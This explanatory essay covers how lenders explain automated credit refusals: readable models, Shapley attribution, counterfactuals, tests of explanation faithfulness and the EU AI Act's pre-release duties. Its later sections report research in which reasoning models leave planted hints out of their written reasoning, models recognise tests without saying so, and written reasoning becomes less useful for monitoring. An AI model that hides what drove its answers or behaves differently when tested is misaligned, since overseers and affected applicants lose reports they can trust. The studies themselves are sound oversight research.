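The EBM's competitors improved between the two dates, while the EBM itself did not get worse. The improvement came mostly from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on many tables and then applied to a new one. According to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), every method in the leaderboard's top ten is now either a tabular foundation model or a highly optimised system that selects and combines models automatically.

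Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees, since the EBM is only about three points behind XGBoost, but it is much harder to defend against the foundation models. If the best available model had an AUC of 0.80 and its error were 20.6 per cent below the EBM's, the EBM's AUC would be about 0.75, and a lender would notice that difference in its defaults.

However, I would not apply that average to any particular lender. It mixes datasets where the loss is large with others where it is negligible, and the benchmark leaves out data that change over time, as data on borrowers do. A lender that claims it needs an opaque model should show how much performance it would lose by using a readable one on its own loans. It will also have to try several readable models, because Billa and colleagues compared 16 of them on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification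 tasks, such as predicting which borrowers will default.

Researchers are also trying to narrow the gap. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a readable neural network that matched XGBoost on two datasets and scored slightly below it on three. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) mentions GAMformer, a foundation model that produces the curves of an additive model in a single pass.

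### Attribution by Shapley values

If the lender chooses an opaque model, it needs a post-hoc method. The most popular kind is attribution, which gives each input a share of the output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed SHAP, which sets these shares using a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players.

The calculation starts from the reference case. Change its inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, and note how far the score moves at each change. The order can matter, so repeat this for every possible order and average the results. The share of input j is:

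φ(j) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out j, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in S. v(S) is the score when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j.

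With our lender's formula, the order makes no difference, and each share is the weight times the difference from the reference. The reference here is an average applicant with an income of 50, a debt ratio of 30 and 0.5 missed payments, who scores 425. The refused applicant's income is 10 lower, so its share is 4 × (−10) = −40. The share for her debt ratio is −30, and the share for her missed payment is −15. The shares add up to −85, which is the difference between her score of 340 and the average applicant's 425.

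Now suppose the lender took another 20 points off anyone with both a debt ratio above 40 and at least one missed payment. She would score 320. The penalty would apply when the second of these two inputs changed, and each comes second in half of the orders, so each gets −10. Debt's share would then be −40, the same as income's. That split is fair in a sense, but the letter would not show that the penalty depended on the combination.

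According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have three properties together: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets a share of zero, and an input's share doesn't fall if the model changes to rely on it more. These properties are good reasons to prefer one formula to another, but they don't determine which reference case to use.

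The main difficulty is computing time. Three inputs give 8 combinations to score, but 30 give more than a billion. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists the usual shortcuts, which include scoring a sample of combinations, fitting a weighted regression to the results, and using faster methods designed for one type of model. Some of the general shortcuts assume the inputs are independent, but income and debt ratio are probably related.

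### The effect of the reference case

The lender could instead compare the applicant with people it barely approved. Suppose they average an income of 42, a debt ratio of 20 and 0.4 missed payments, which gives a score of 416.

| | Against the average applicant (425) | Against a narrowly approved applicant (416) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −40 | −8 |
| Debt ratio | −30 | −50 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −18 |
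| Total | −85 | −76 |

The main reason for the refusal has changed from income to debt, although the model, the applicant and the score are the same. Both columns are correct. An applicant given the first explanation might look for a better-paid job, while one given the second might pay off a loan.

Even the simple breakdown of her score, in which income added 160 points and debt took off 90, relies on an unstated reference case of someone with no income, no debts and no missed payments. Her income counts in her favour compared with that person.

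For a refusal, the narrowly approved group seems the better comparison, because the applicant wants to know what separated her from people who got the loan. But the group may be small, and its averages could shift from month to month. The official commentary on Regulation B accepts both comparisons for selecting the principal reasons, so two American lenders with identical formulas could lawfully send her different reasons. Drafters of an explanation duty should consider fixing the reference case, or at least requiring the deployer to name it, because otherwise a deployer can try several and report the least awkward reason.

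### Counterfactual search

A counterfactual explanation avoids ranking the factors. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, recommend it partly because the applicant can use it without understanding the model.

To find a counterfactual, the lender's software looks for an altered file x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

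λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real file, f(x′) is the score of the altered file, and y′ is the target score of 400. The first term penalises missing the target, and the second penalises moving far from the real file. The software solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time so that a miss counts for more, until the score is close enough to 400.

Our applicant could reach 400 with an income of 55 or a debt ratio of 15, but also with a clean payment record and a debt ratio of 30, or with an income of 50 and a debt ratio of 35. Which of these is nearest depends on how d measures distance, and a careless choice can give absurd answers. If d is the sum of the squared changes in raw units, the nearest file that scores 400 has an income of 40.3, a debt ratio of 44.9 and roughly minus one missed payment. This happens because d treats one missed payment as the same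 size of change as 1,000 euros of income, even though a missed payment changes the score by 30 points.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades. When they used squared changes in raw units, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of −1.6. They recommend dividing each absolute change by that input's median absolute deviation, the typical distance of people in the data from the median, and then adding up the results. This tends to produce answers that change only one or two inputs. The same student now needed only a different entrance exam score. For both Black students among the five examples, the answer also included being white, which showed that the predictions depended on race.

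Scaling can change the answer for our applicant too. In raw units, 15 more income is a smaller change than 30 less debt ratio. But if incomes typically lie 6 from the median and debt ratios 15, the changes become 2.5 and 2, and debt is now the nearer route. (If more than half of all applicants have never missed a payment, the deviation for that input is zero and the formula divides by zero, so the lender needs another scale for it.)

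These statements also assume that everything else stays the same, which may not be realistic. If the debt ratio is her debt as a percentage of her income, a higher income lowers it. With her debts unchanged, she would reach 400 at an income of about 50.4, so the 55 given in a letter would be higher than necessary. Wachter and colleagues knowingly ignored such links because they thought that accurate causal models were too hard to build and explain, and that independent changes were good enough for spotting errors in a file. They also suggest giving several different counterfactuals, since a single one may involve something the person can't change.

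### A language model's written reasons

A lender might have a language model read the file, recommend a decision and give its reasons in the same reply. The model generates these reasons word by word as a likely continuation of the file and its instructions, not through a separate calculation. If it states the decision first, the written reasons cannot have contributed to it. If it writes the reasons first, they are part of the text from which it generates the decision, but they may still be unfaithful, meaning that they do not report what actually produced the decision.

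This method is the cheapest and gives the most fluent result. A model might give the plausible explanation that the lender refused our applicant because of her missed payment, even though a clean record would have left her at 370. The wording may also change from one run to the next, so the lender should keep the text it sent, along with the instructions and the model version.

It is safer to leave the scoring to the formula, calculate the shares or counterfactuals separately, and have the language model turn them into a letter. A clerk or a simple program can then check every number in the letter.

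### Matching the method to the duty

| Method | Cost | What it can reveal of a trade secret | Legal wording it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable model | Possible loss of accuracy; very little per explanation | The whole formula, if the lender shows its working | The "procedure and principles actually applied" (GDPR) |
| Shapley values | Many model runs, or an approximation | All the weights of a linear formula, if the applicant knows the reference case; much less of a complex model | "Specific principal reasons" (Regulation B); "main elements of the decision" (AI Act) |
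| Counterfactual search | One search per applicant, plus the choice of a sensible distance | The approval boundary near her case; a simple formula, if scores come with it | How far a change in her data would have changed the result (GDPR) |
| Language model's reasons | Very little to write, more to check | Anything in its instructions, such as an internal limit | None on its own; useful for plain wording |

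Shapley values can leak the lender's formula in a way that is easy to miss. If the lender tells our applicant that her income lowered her score by 40 points compared with an average income of 50, she can divide 40 by the difference of 10 to get the weight, 4. If she knows the formula is linear, she can work out all of it from one letter that gives all three shares, the three averages and the reference score. Withholding the averages protects the formula, but then she can't tell what the shares mean.

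Article 86 and the Colorado law both require a description of the system's role in the decision. None of these methods can provide one, so the lender has to write it separately.

The last step is the letter. For our applicant it might read:

> We refused your application because your debt ratio of 45 per cent is high compared with applicants we narrowly approved, who average 20 per cent. We would have approved it if your debt ratio had been 15 per cent, or your income €55,000, with no other changes. Our file shows an income of €40,000 and one missed payment.

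The letter includes the reference case and two possible routes but omits the scores, so she can work out only that a unit of income counts twice as much as a unit of debt ratio. The letter's final sentence may be the most useful to her because she can check it against her own records, though it explains nothing about the model.

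## Checking whether an explanation is true to the system

The refused applicant can check the facts in the letter against her own papers, but she can't find out whether the lender would have approved her at a debt ratio of 15, because only the lender can run the scoring system. With the one-line formula, anyone who has it could work out the answer by hand. With an opaque model and a post-hoc explanation, someone has to test whether the explanation matches what the model did. An explanation can be clear and still be wrong, as CK learned when Dun & Bradstreet's disclosure contradicted the profile behind her refusal.

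A tester can change the inputs named in the explanation, randomize the model's parameters, compare several explanation methods, or plant a known cause and see whether it appears in the explanation.

### Changing the inputs

If, according to the letter, a debt ratio of 15 would have brought approval, the tester enters 15, leaves the rest of the file unchanged and runs the model again. If the result is still a refusal, the letter is false. To test an attribution, the tester resets the inputs with the largest shares to their reference values, which should change the score a lot, and then does the same with the inputs that have the smallest shares. The explanation fails if the score stays the same in the first test or changes a lot in the second.

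The tester should also change inputs that the explanation leaves out. Suppose the lender's model uses postcodes but the letter doesn't mention them. Every figure in the letter could pass the test, and the applicant still wouldn't know that the same application would score 30 points higher with a postcode from another district.

The right test also depends on exactly what the explanation means. In the version of the formula with the 20-point penalty for having both a debt ratio above 40 and a missed payment, Shapley values give her debt ratio a share of −40 and her missed payment a share of −25, compared with the average applicant. Changing only the debt ratio to the average of 30 raises the score by 50, and changing only the missed payments to the average of 0.5 raises it by 35. Neither result matches its share, because either change removes the whole 20-point penalty, while each share includes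 only half of it. Changing both raises the score by 65, matching the two shares combined. So the attribution is correct, but a tester who expected each share to predict the effect of changing one input would reject it.

The altered file may also be unlike any real applicant's. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that many explanation methods query the model at points unlike most of the data. The model's output at those points may have little to do with how it treats real applicants, and a test that uses the same points has the same weakness.

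### Scrambling the model

For this test, the tester randomly shuffles the repayments and defaults among the borrowers in the lender's old loan data, then trains the model again. The new model has no real relationship between borrowers and outcomes to learn. If the explanation for our applicant still gives her debt ratio the largest share, and about the same share as before, it is poor evidence that the original model had learned anything about debt.

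Bordt and colleagues trained one classifier properly on a breast cancer dataset, reaching 96 per cent accuracy, and trained another of the same kind on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. This one example doesn't show how often the problem occurs, but it should worry anyone who has to judge an explanation by looking at it, because a chart of each feature's contribution looks equally authoritative in both cases.

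Passing the test shows only that the explanation depends on the model. Bordt and colleagues accept that such checks can rule out unreasonable methods, but they argue that no check can show which of two reasonable methods is more correct.

### Comparing methods on the same output

Bordt and colleagues also ran four explanation methods on one person's result from a model that used 12 inputs to predict income. A version of SHAP attributed a large share of the result to the first input, while DiCE, a counterfactual method, ranked the ninth input highest.

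Results like this are common enough to have a name. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared six methods on four datasets and eight models and found that the methods often disagreed. They also interviewed people who use these methods at work. Of these, 84 per cent had met the problem in their day-to-day work, and the researchers found no principled way in which practitioners resolved it. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the median rank correlation in that study was below 0.5 between methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. (A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the inputs in the same order, and 0 means that their orders are unrelated.)

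*Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reproduces the disagreement between methods on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and argues that it comes mainly from methods measuring different effects, so it need not mean that any of them is wrong. In the same way, our lender's main reason changed from income to debt when the reference case changed, even though the method stayed the same.

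*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats disagreement between methods as informative only if they share the same basic settings, including the reference case. Before comparing two methods, a tester should confirm that both explain the same output and divide the inputs in the same way. If one method gives the debt ratio a share of −30 in one run and −12 in the next, with the same model, file and settings, that is a real failure, usually because the method scored too few combinations of inputs.

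Bordt and colleagues anticipated the objection that their four methods measure different things, and replied that this was what they wanted to show. I think the objection and the reply are both right. Disagreement between the methods doesn't prove that an explanation is false, but a law that requires only a faithful explanation lets the lender choose which effect to measure.

FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) compares tools for credit models. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford to evaluate products from seven technology companies and several open-source tools. In a short paper from the project, Blattner, Stark and colleagues judge tools by their "usability" and concentrate on whether they help a lender find a less discriminatory alternative to its model. This standard differs from faithfulness. A tool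 might correctly report that income accounts for most of the gap in approvals between two groups, yet not help the lender find a model that narrows the gap without approving more people who default.

### What an attribution leaves open

Even a correctly calculated attribution may not answer the applicant's question. Suppose she learns that her income of 40 cost her 40 points compared with the average income of 50, and she wants to know whether an income of 45 would help. Here are the points that two possible models give for income, with everything else the same:

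| Income (thousands of euros) | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 160 | 160 |
| 45 | 180 | 150 |
| 50 | 200 | 200 |

Her share is −40 under both models because the calculation uses only the points at 40 and 50. But a rise to 45 would gain her 20 points under model A and lose her 10 under model B.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that any attribution method that is complete and linear can fail to show how a model behaves close to the applicant's file. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference from the reference, and linear if the attribution for the sum of two models is the sum of their attributions. Shapley values satisfy both conditions. If the class of models is flexible enough, then for any share and any behavior close to the applicant's file, some model has both. Someone who has only the share may therefore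 do no better than guessing whether a little more income would help.

The theorem doesn't affect our lender's original formula, in which each extra thousand euros adds 4 points at every income. Anyone who can query model B will find the problem immediately by entering 45. The result is therefore a reason to check attributions by changing the inputs, rather than rely on them alone.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limit, which is that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" now means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order. The paper includes a computer-checked proof. Suppose that borrowers with high debt ratios also tend to miss payments. Two models could then predict default equally well, one relying mostly on debt and the other mostly on missed payments. A faithful ranking puts debt first for one model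 and missed payments first for the other. A stable and complete ranking has to put the same input first for both, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

For an explanation duty, stability seems the right property to give up, because a particular model produced the refusal and, under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the applicant is entitled to an explanation of the procedure "actually applied" to her. But a lender that retrains its model every quarter could refuse her in March because of her debts and in June because of her missed payment, even though nothing in her file had changed, and both letters would be true. The lender could instead report that the two inputs count about equally, which gives up completeness but would probably confuse her less.

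### The lender's choice of explanation

Bordt and colleagues use this freedom of choice to make a general argument against post-hoc explanations, starting with the interests of the people involved. A developer who wants to fix a model, or a company working with the doctors who use its software, gains from an accurate explanation. A bank that has refused a loan may not, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the refusal. Bordt and colleagues call the first kind of situation cooperative and the second adversarial, and they think most legal demands for explanation are adversarial.

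They then argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output that an explanation could get right or wrong. The bank can therefore choose among many plausible explanations. It has several ways to influence the result:

- The method and its settings. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs and a common opaque model, more than 100 different counterfactual explanations existed for each person.
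- The model. On a diabetes dataset, a linear model and a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person on whom they agreed. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for boosted trees, for a typical person, also worked for logistic regression.
- The reference data. In an artificial example with two groups of people, changing the reference from one group to everybody moved almost the whole attribution from one input to the other.

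An outside examiner would have trouble objecting to any of these choices, because there is seldom only one reasonable option. A bank can get a convenient explanation by choosing among reasonable options, though researchers have also shown that explanations can be made to hide a forbidden factor. Bordt and colleagues conclude that legislators who won't accept this much discretion should require readable models, and that outsiders should test the decisions directly where opaque models are allowed.

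The argument is convincing about how explanations are selected, but less so if it means that post-hoc explanations can't be false. "We would have approved you with a debt ratio of 15" is true or false of a given model, however many other statements are also true. All of the hundred counterfactuals for a German borrower were true of the model, but the bank decides which one she sees. Legislators could restrict that choice by requiring a fixed reference case or several counterfactuals, but they would find it much harder to control the bank's choice between two equally accurate models.

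Readable models still leave some discretion in explaining a decision. Our lender can pick a convenient reference case even with a one-line formula, though an examiner who has the formula could notice. Bordt and colleagues expect that large parts of their criticism would not apply to readable models, but say they know of no research on such models in adversarial settings.

### Planting a cause in a language model

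A tester who knows the right answer in advance can check an explanation against it. This is easy with a tool that calculates Shapley values. The tester runs the tool on our lender's formula, treating the formula as opaque, and checks whether the shares come out at −40, −30 and −15. A language model's written reasons don't come from a known formula, so the tester has to plant a known cause instead.

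If a language model recommends approving a loan, a tester can add a sentence to the file saying that the branch manager thinks the applicant is a poor risk, then run the model again. If the model now recommends refusal, the added sentence very probably caused the change. An explanation for the refusal that mentions only the debt ratio is then unfaithful because it omits the manager's opinion.

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the best-known experiment of this kind in 2025. They planted six types of hint in multiple-choice questions and tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written working acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent.

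Young repeated the experiment on 12 newer and older models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each type of hint. All the hints for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. One hint claimed that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened in 10,276 runs. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the working text acknowledged the hint.

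It did so in 69.7 per cent of those runs. The rate for individual models went from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had almost no relation to their size. The type of hint mattered too:

| Planted hint | Acknowledged when it changed the answer |
|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% |
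| What the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

A manager's remark in a loan file is most like the professor's opinion, so a lender shouldn't take much comfort from the overall average.

The applicant would also see less than Young's judge did, because a lender would normally send her only the final answer and keep the working text. Young searched both texts for keywords connected with the hint and found them, on average, in about 87.5 per cent of working texts and 28.6 per cent of final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but part of it may arise because the instructions asked the model to select exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room for reasons.

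These percentages depend heavily on the judge. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent in Young's experiment and 39 per cent in Anthropic's. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a possible change in the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) examines the effect of the definition by judging the same 10,276 runs in different ways. A keyword search backed by a panel of three language models put the overall rate at 82.6 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 put it at 69.7. The keyword method ranked Qwen3.5-27B first among the 12 models, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked it seventh. For the professor hints, the keyword method counted 883 cases as faithful that Claude Sonnet 4 did not, while Claude Sonnet 4 counted only two that the keyword method did not. This is probably partly because a text can mention the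 professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A regulator who wanted a pass mark for faithfulness would therefore also have to specify the judge.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a stricter test, in which researchers inserted the cause into the model's reasoning trace. One inserted passage was an instruction to leave Einstein out of an answer where he would normally appear, with the explanation that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. Models' outputs followed such passages, but the models did not give them as the reason. In a lending case, a model's later account of a refusal could therefore differ from the reasoning the lender has on file.

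Written reasoning may be even less useful in the newest models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less informative for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), expects the trend to continue as models become more capable. It relies on two indirect measures, how well a model solves problems without written reasoning and how far it can control the content of that reasoning, and describes both as imperfect.

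### Reading a model's internal activity

If a model's explanations are unreliable, one could try to look inside it. A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent and how they lead to an output.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's activations into ordinary sentences. One extra copy of the model writes a description of an activation, and a second copy reconstructs the activation from the description alone. Training rewards a close match between the reconstruction and the original. The idea is that if the second copy can rebuild the activation, the description must contain much of the information in it. However, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations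 of LLM Activations* that the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful.

The method can find things that the written reasoning omits. One test examined whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files. The descriptions showed signs 16 per cent of the time that the model had recognised that it was being tested, although its written reasoning never mentioned this.

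Anthropic also deliberately trained a small model to have a hidden motive, which produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe. It then asked an auditor to find the motive without access to the training data. The new method raised the auditor's success rate from under 3 per cent to between 12 and 15 per cent, though most attempts still failed.

The descriptions can also be false. One mentioned a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text. An auditor can catch this kind of error by rereading the text, but cannot check statements about the model's reasoning this way. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across descriptions and tries to confirm them by independent methods. The amount of computation required is another obstacle, because the method generates hundreds of tokens (word fragments) for each activation.

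In an update published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey gives the declining value of written reasoning as a reason to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect activations directly. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand fully how networks work, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

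Other researchers are more hopeful about understanding the parts of a network. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Goodfire, reports that individual neurons can be described concisely and behave predictably. This could eventually help to explain decisions, but describing one neuron falls far short of explaining why a loan was refused. For now, a deployer could use these tools to raise a suspicion about a decision, but would need other evidence to confirm it.

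### Who can do the checking

An imperfect explanation can still be useful. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside debugging, validation and verification. On this view, our lender's letter is valuable partly because it commits the lender to statements that someone can test, which a sentence like "Our system assessed your application as a whole" would not do. If the lender writes that a debt ratio of 15 would have been enough and the model still refuses the applicant at 15, she can complain about a specific false statement.

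But the applicant can't run the test. The tester has to submit altered files to the exact version of the model that scored her and check its output. The tester could be a court's expert, a data protection authority or an outside auditor, with whatever access the law gives them. For the scramble test, they also need the training data and the means to retrain the model.

Bordt and colleagues reply that an examiner who can query the model no longer needs the lender's explanation. For example, the examiner can look for discrimination by choosing a set of files and comparing the results for different groups. They are surely right about discrimination, since a lender has little reason to publish an explanation that reveals it.

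The reply is weaker for one applicant's refusal. The examiner still has to find out what led to her score of 340 by varying her file and watching the score change, which amounts to producing another explanation. Bordt and colleagues concede that an examiner's tests might resemble some explanation methods, but they want the examiner to design and run the tests instead of the company whose decision is in dispute. The lender's letter can still save the examiner time by showing which combinations of inputs to try first, since a model with 30 inputs has far too many to try them all.

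A lender that uses a language model may also have limited access to it. If the lender rents the model over the internet, it can add a sentence to a file and compare the model's answers with and without it, and it should probably do this before sending anyone the model's reasons. But it usually can't read the model's activations. Only the developer, or someone running a model whose weights are public, can do that.

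## What the law requires before release

A tester who checks the lender's letter can only start after the refusal. Pre-release rules apply before anyone has asked for a loan. From December 2027 the EU AI Act will require our lender, as the provider of its own scoring system, to take these steps before it uses a new one:

1. Decide whether the system is high-risk (Article 6).
2. Identify the risks and reduce them (Article 9).
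3. Test the system against limits chosen in advance (Articles 9 and 15).
4. Write the technical documentation (Article 11 and Annex IV).
5. Complete a conformity assessment (Article 43).
6. Sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE marking, the same mark that appears on toys and kettles (Articles 47 and 48).
7. Register the system in an EU database (Article 49).

### Deciding whether a system is high-risk

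Credit scoring is on the Annex III list of high-risk uses, unless the purpose is to detect financial fraud. A separate rule covers AI in products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, where product law already requires an outside body to check them.

A system on the Annex III list is exempt from the high-risk rules if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. A program that copies salaries from payslips into the loan file would probably be exempt. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, so it doesn't cover the lender's score. Profiling includes using software to evaluate someone's finances from their personal data.

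The provider decides for itself whether a listed system is high-risk. If it concludes that the system is not, it must write down its assessment, register the system anyway and show the assessment to the authorities on request. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these judgements by 2 February 2026, but the guidelines were still in draft in June, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026).

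### Testing against limits the provider chooses

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life. The provider must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate how serious they are, and take measures against them, preferably by changing the design. It must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. Any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The article doesn't specify who makes this judgment, so the provider makes it in the first instance.

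One risk in our lender's case is that a failed bank transfer counts as a missed payment. The lender could reduce this risk by not counting a payment as missed if it arrives within a week of the due date.

The provider must then test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to its purpose. This is a release condition, like our lender's limit of 4 defaults in 100. But the Act lets the provider choose both the metric and the threshold. If 6 in 100 approved borrowers default, our lender would have to change its formula, while a competitor that had chosen a limit of 8 in 100 could release an identical one.

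The choice of metric matters at least as much. Article 9 addresses harm to people, but a default rate mainly measures the lender's own losses. A lender could meet almost any limit on defaults by refusing nearly everyone. To test for harm to applicants, it would need to measure something like the difference in refusal rates between women and men.

Article 15 adds that the system must reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and maintain it. Robustness means that the system copes with errors, such as a clerk typing a debt ratio as 450 instead of 45. Cybersecurity includes resisting people who plant false records in the training data. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs. This matters for a lender that retrains on its own loans, because it only sees repayments from people it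 approved.

The provider has to state the accuracy level in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no numerical minimum for accuracy or the other properties. This is reasonable, because no single error rate could suit credit scoring, exam marking and asylum claims. The Act instead requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

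Article 10 requires training and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. If the lender's staff chose the weights by hand, there are no training data, and these rules apply only to the old loans the lender uses for testing.

### The technical documentation

Before release, the provider has to write a file that shows how the system meets these requirements. Annex IV sets its minimum contents, which include:

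- the system's purpose and version;
- the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and the relevance of the different parameters;
- where the data came from, and how the provider selected and cleaned them;
- the test procedures and the metrics for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts;
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed;
- the expected accuracy overall and for particular groups;
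- the reasons why the chosen metrics are appropriate.

Our lender would therefore have to record why a missed payment deducts 30 points and how it measured possible discrimination. A lender that never looked for discrimination would have an obvious gap in its file.

Annex IV requires reasons for the metrics but doesn't mention thresholds by name, though they should appear in the description of the risk management system. Dated test reports could help an inspector discover that a lender changed its threshold after seeing a bad result, if the lender also dated its decision to set the threshold. A similar rule should explicitly require that date.

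The authorities can demand this file for ten years after release, but these provisions give the refused applicant no right to see it. She may benefit indirectly from Article 13, which requires a provider to design its system so that deployers can interpret the output. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", what the system can do to help explain its output. A lender that buys its scores from an agency would need this information to give her the explanation that Article 86 requires.

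### Who carries out the conformity assessment

The Act has two assessment procedures of its own. Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI, the provider carries out the whole assessment itself. It checks that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation it wrote to decide whether the system meets the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the monitoring plans match that documentation. None of these steps requires a new test.

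Under Annex VII, a notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority, examines both the quality management system and the documentation. It can get full access to the training and test data where it needs them, and it can require more evidence or further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run suitable ones itself. It can also inspect the trained model and its parameters, but only when every other reasonable way of verifying conformity has failed. If it refuses a certificate, it must give detailed reasons. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before the body must reassess the system, and the body carries out periodic audits in the meantime.

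The division between the two procedures, as it appears in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, is as follows:

| System | Procedure | Assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, recruitment, education, public benefits, policing, asylum, courts and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | Annex VI | The provider alone |
| Biometric systems (point 1), if the provider has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications | Annex VI or VII, as the provider prefers | The provider or a notified body |
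| Biometric systems without such standards or specifications, or where the provider applied them only in part | Annex VII | A notified body |
| AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | The procedure in the relevant product law | Depends on that law |

(When a biometric system under Annex VII is for the police, immigration or asylum authorities, or an EU institution, a public market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.)

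Our lender assesses its own system. So does a company that makes a lie detector for the police or a tool for examining asylum claims, although a mistake by either system could do more harm than a refused loan. The Commission can extend the Annex VII procedure to these systems, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies to carry out the assessments.

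### Declaration and registration

After the assessment, the provider signs a declaration, under its "sole responsibility", that the system meets the requirements, and must keep the declaration up to date. The provider then adds the CE marking, in digital form for software, and registers the system.

The registration includes the system's purpose, a short description of its inputs and operating logic, the declaration, and the instructions for use. Since the instructions must state the accuracy level, an outsider should be able to look up how accurate the lender says its system is. The test reports that support this figure don't go into the database. Entries for policing, migration and border control contain less information and go into a section that the public cannot see.

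The lender needs a new assessment if it makes a substantial modification, which is a change that it had not planned in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Cutting the penalty for a missed payment from 30 points to 20 might or might not qualify. Under internal control, the lender again makes the first judgement about whether it does.

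### How far the harmonised standards have come

Numerical limits in the EU system, if they come at all, are most likely to come from harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then checks whether each standard accurately reflects the Act and, if it does, submits the standard's reference for publication in the Official Journal of the EU. Once the reference is published, authorities presume that a system that follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

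Work on the standards is late. A timeline published by the Council of the European Union shows that the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which it later moved to August 2026. In October 2025 the two organisations responsible, CEN and CENELEC, allowed AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the earlier consultation went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When they skip the vote, they leave the consultation comments for the next version, so providers may at first follow a text with known objections.

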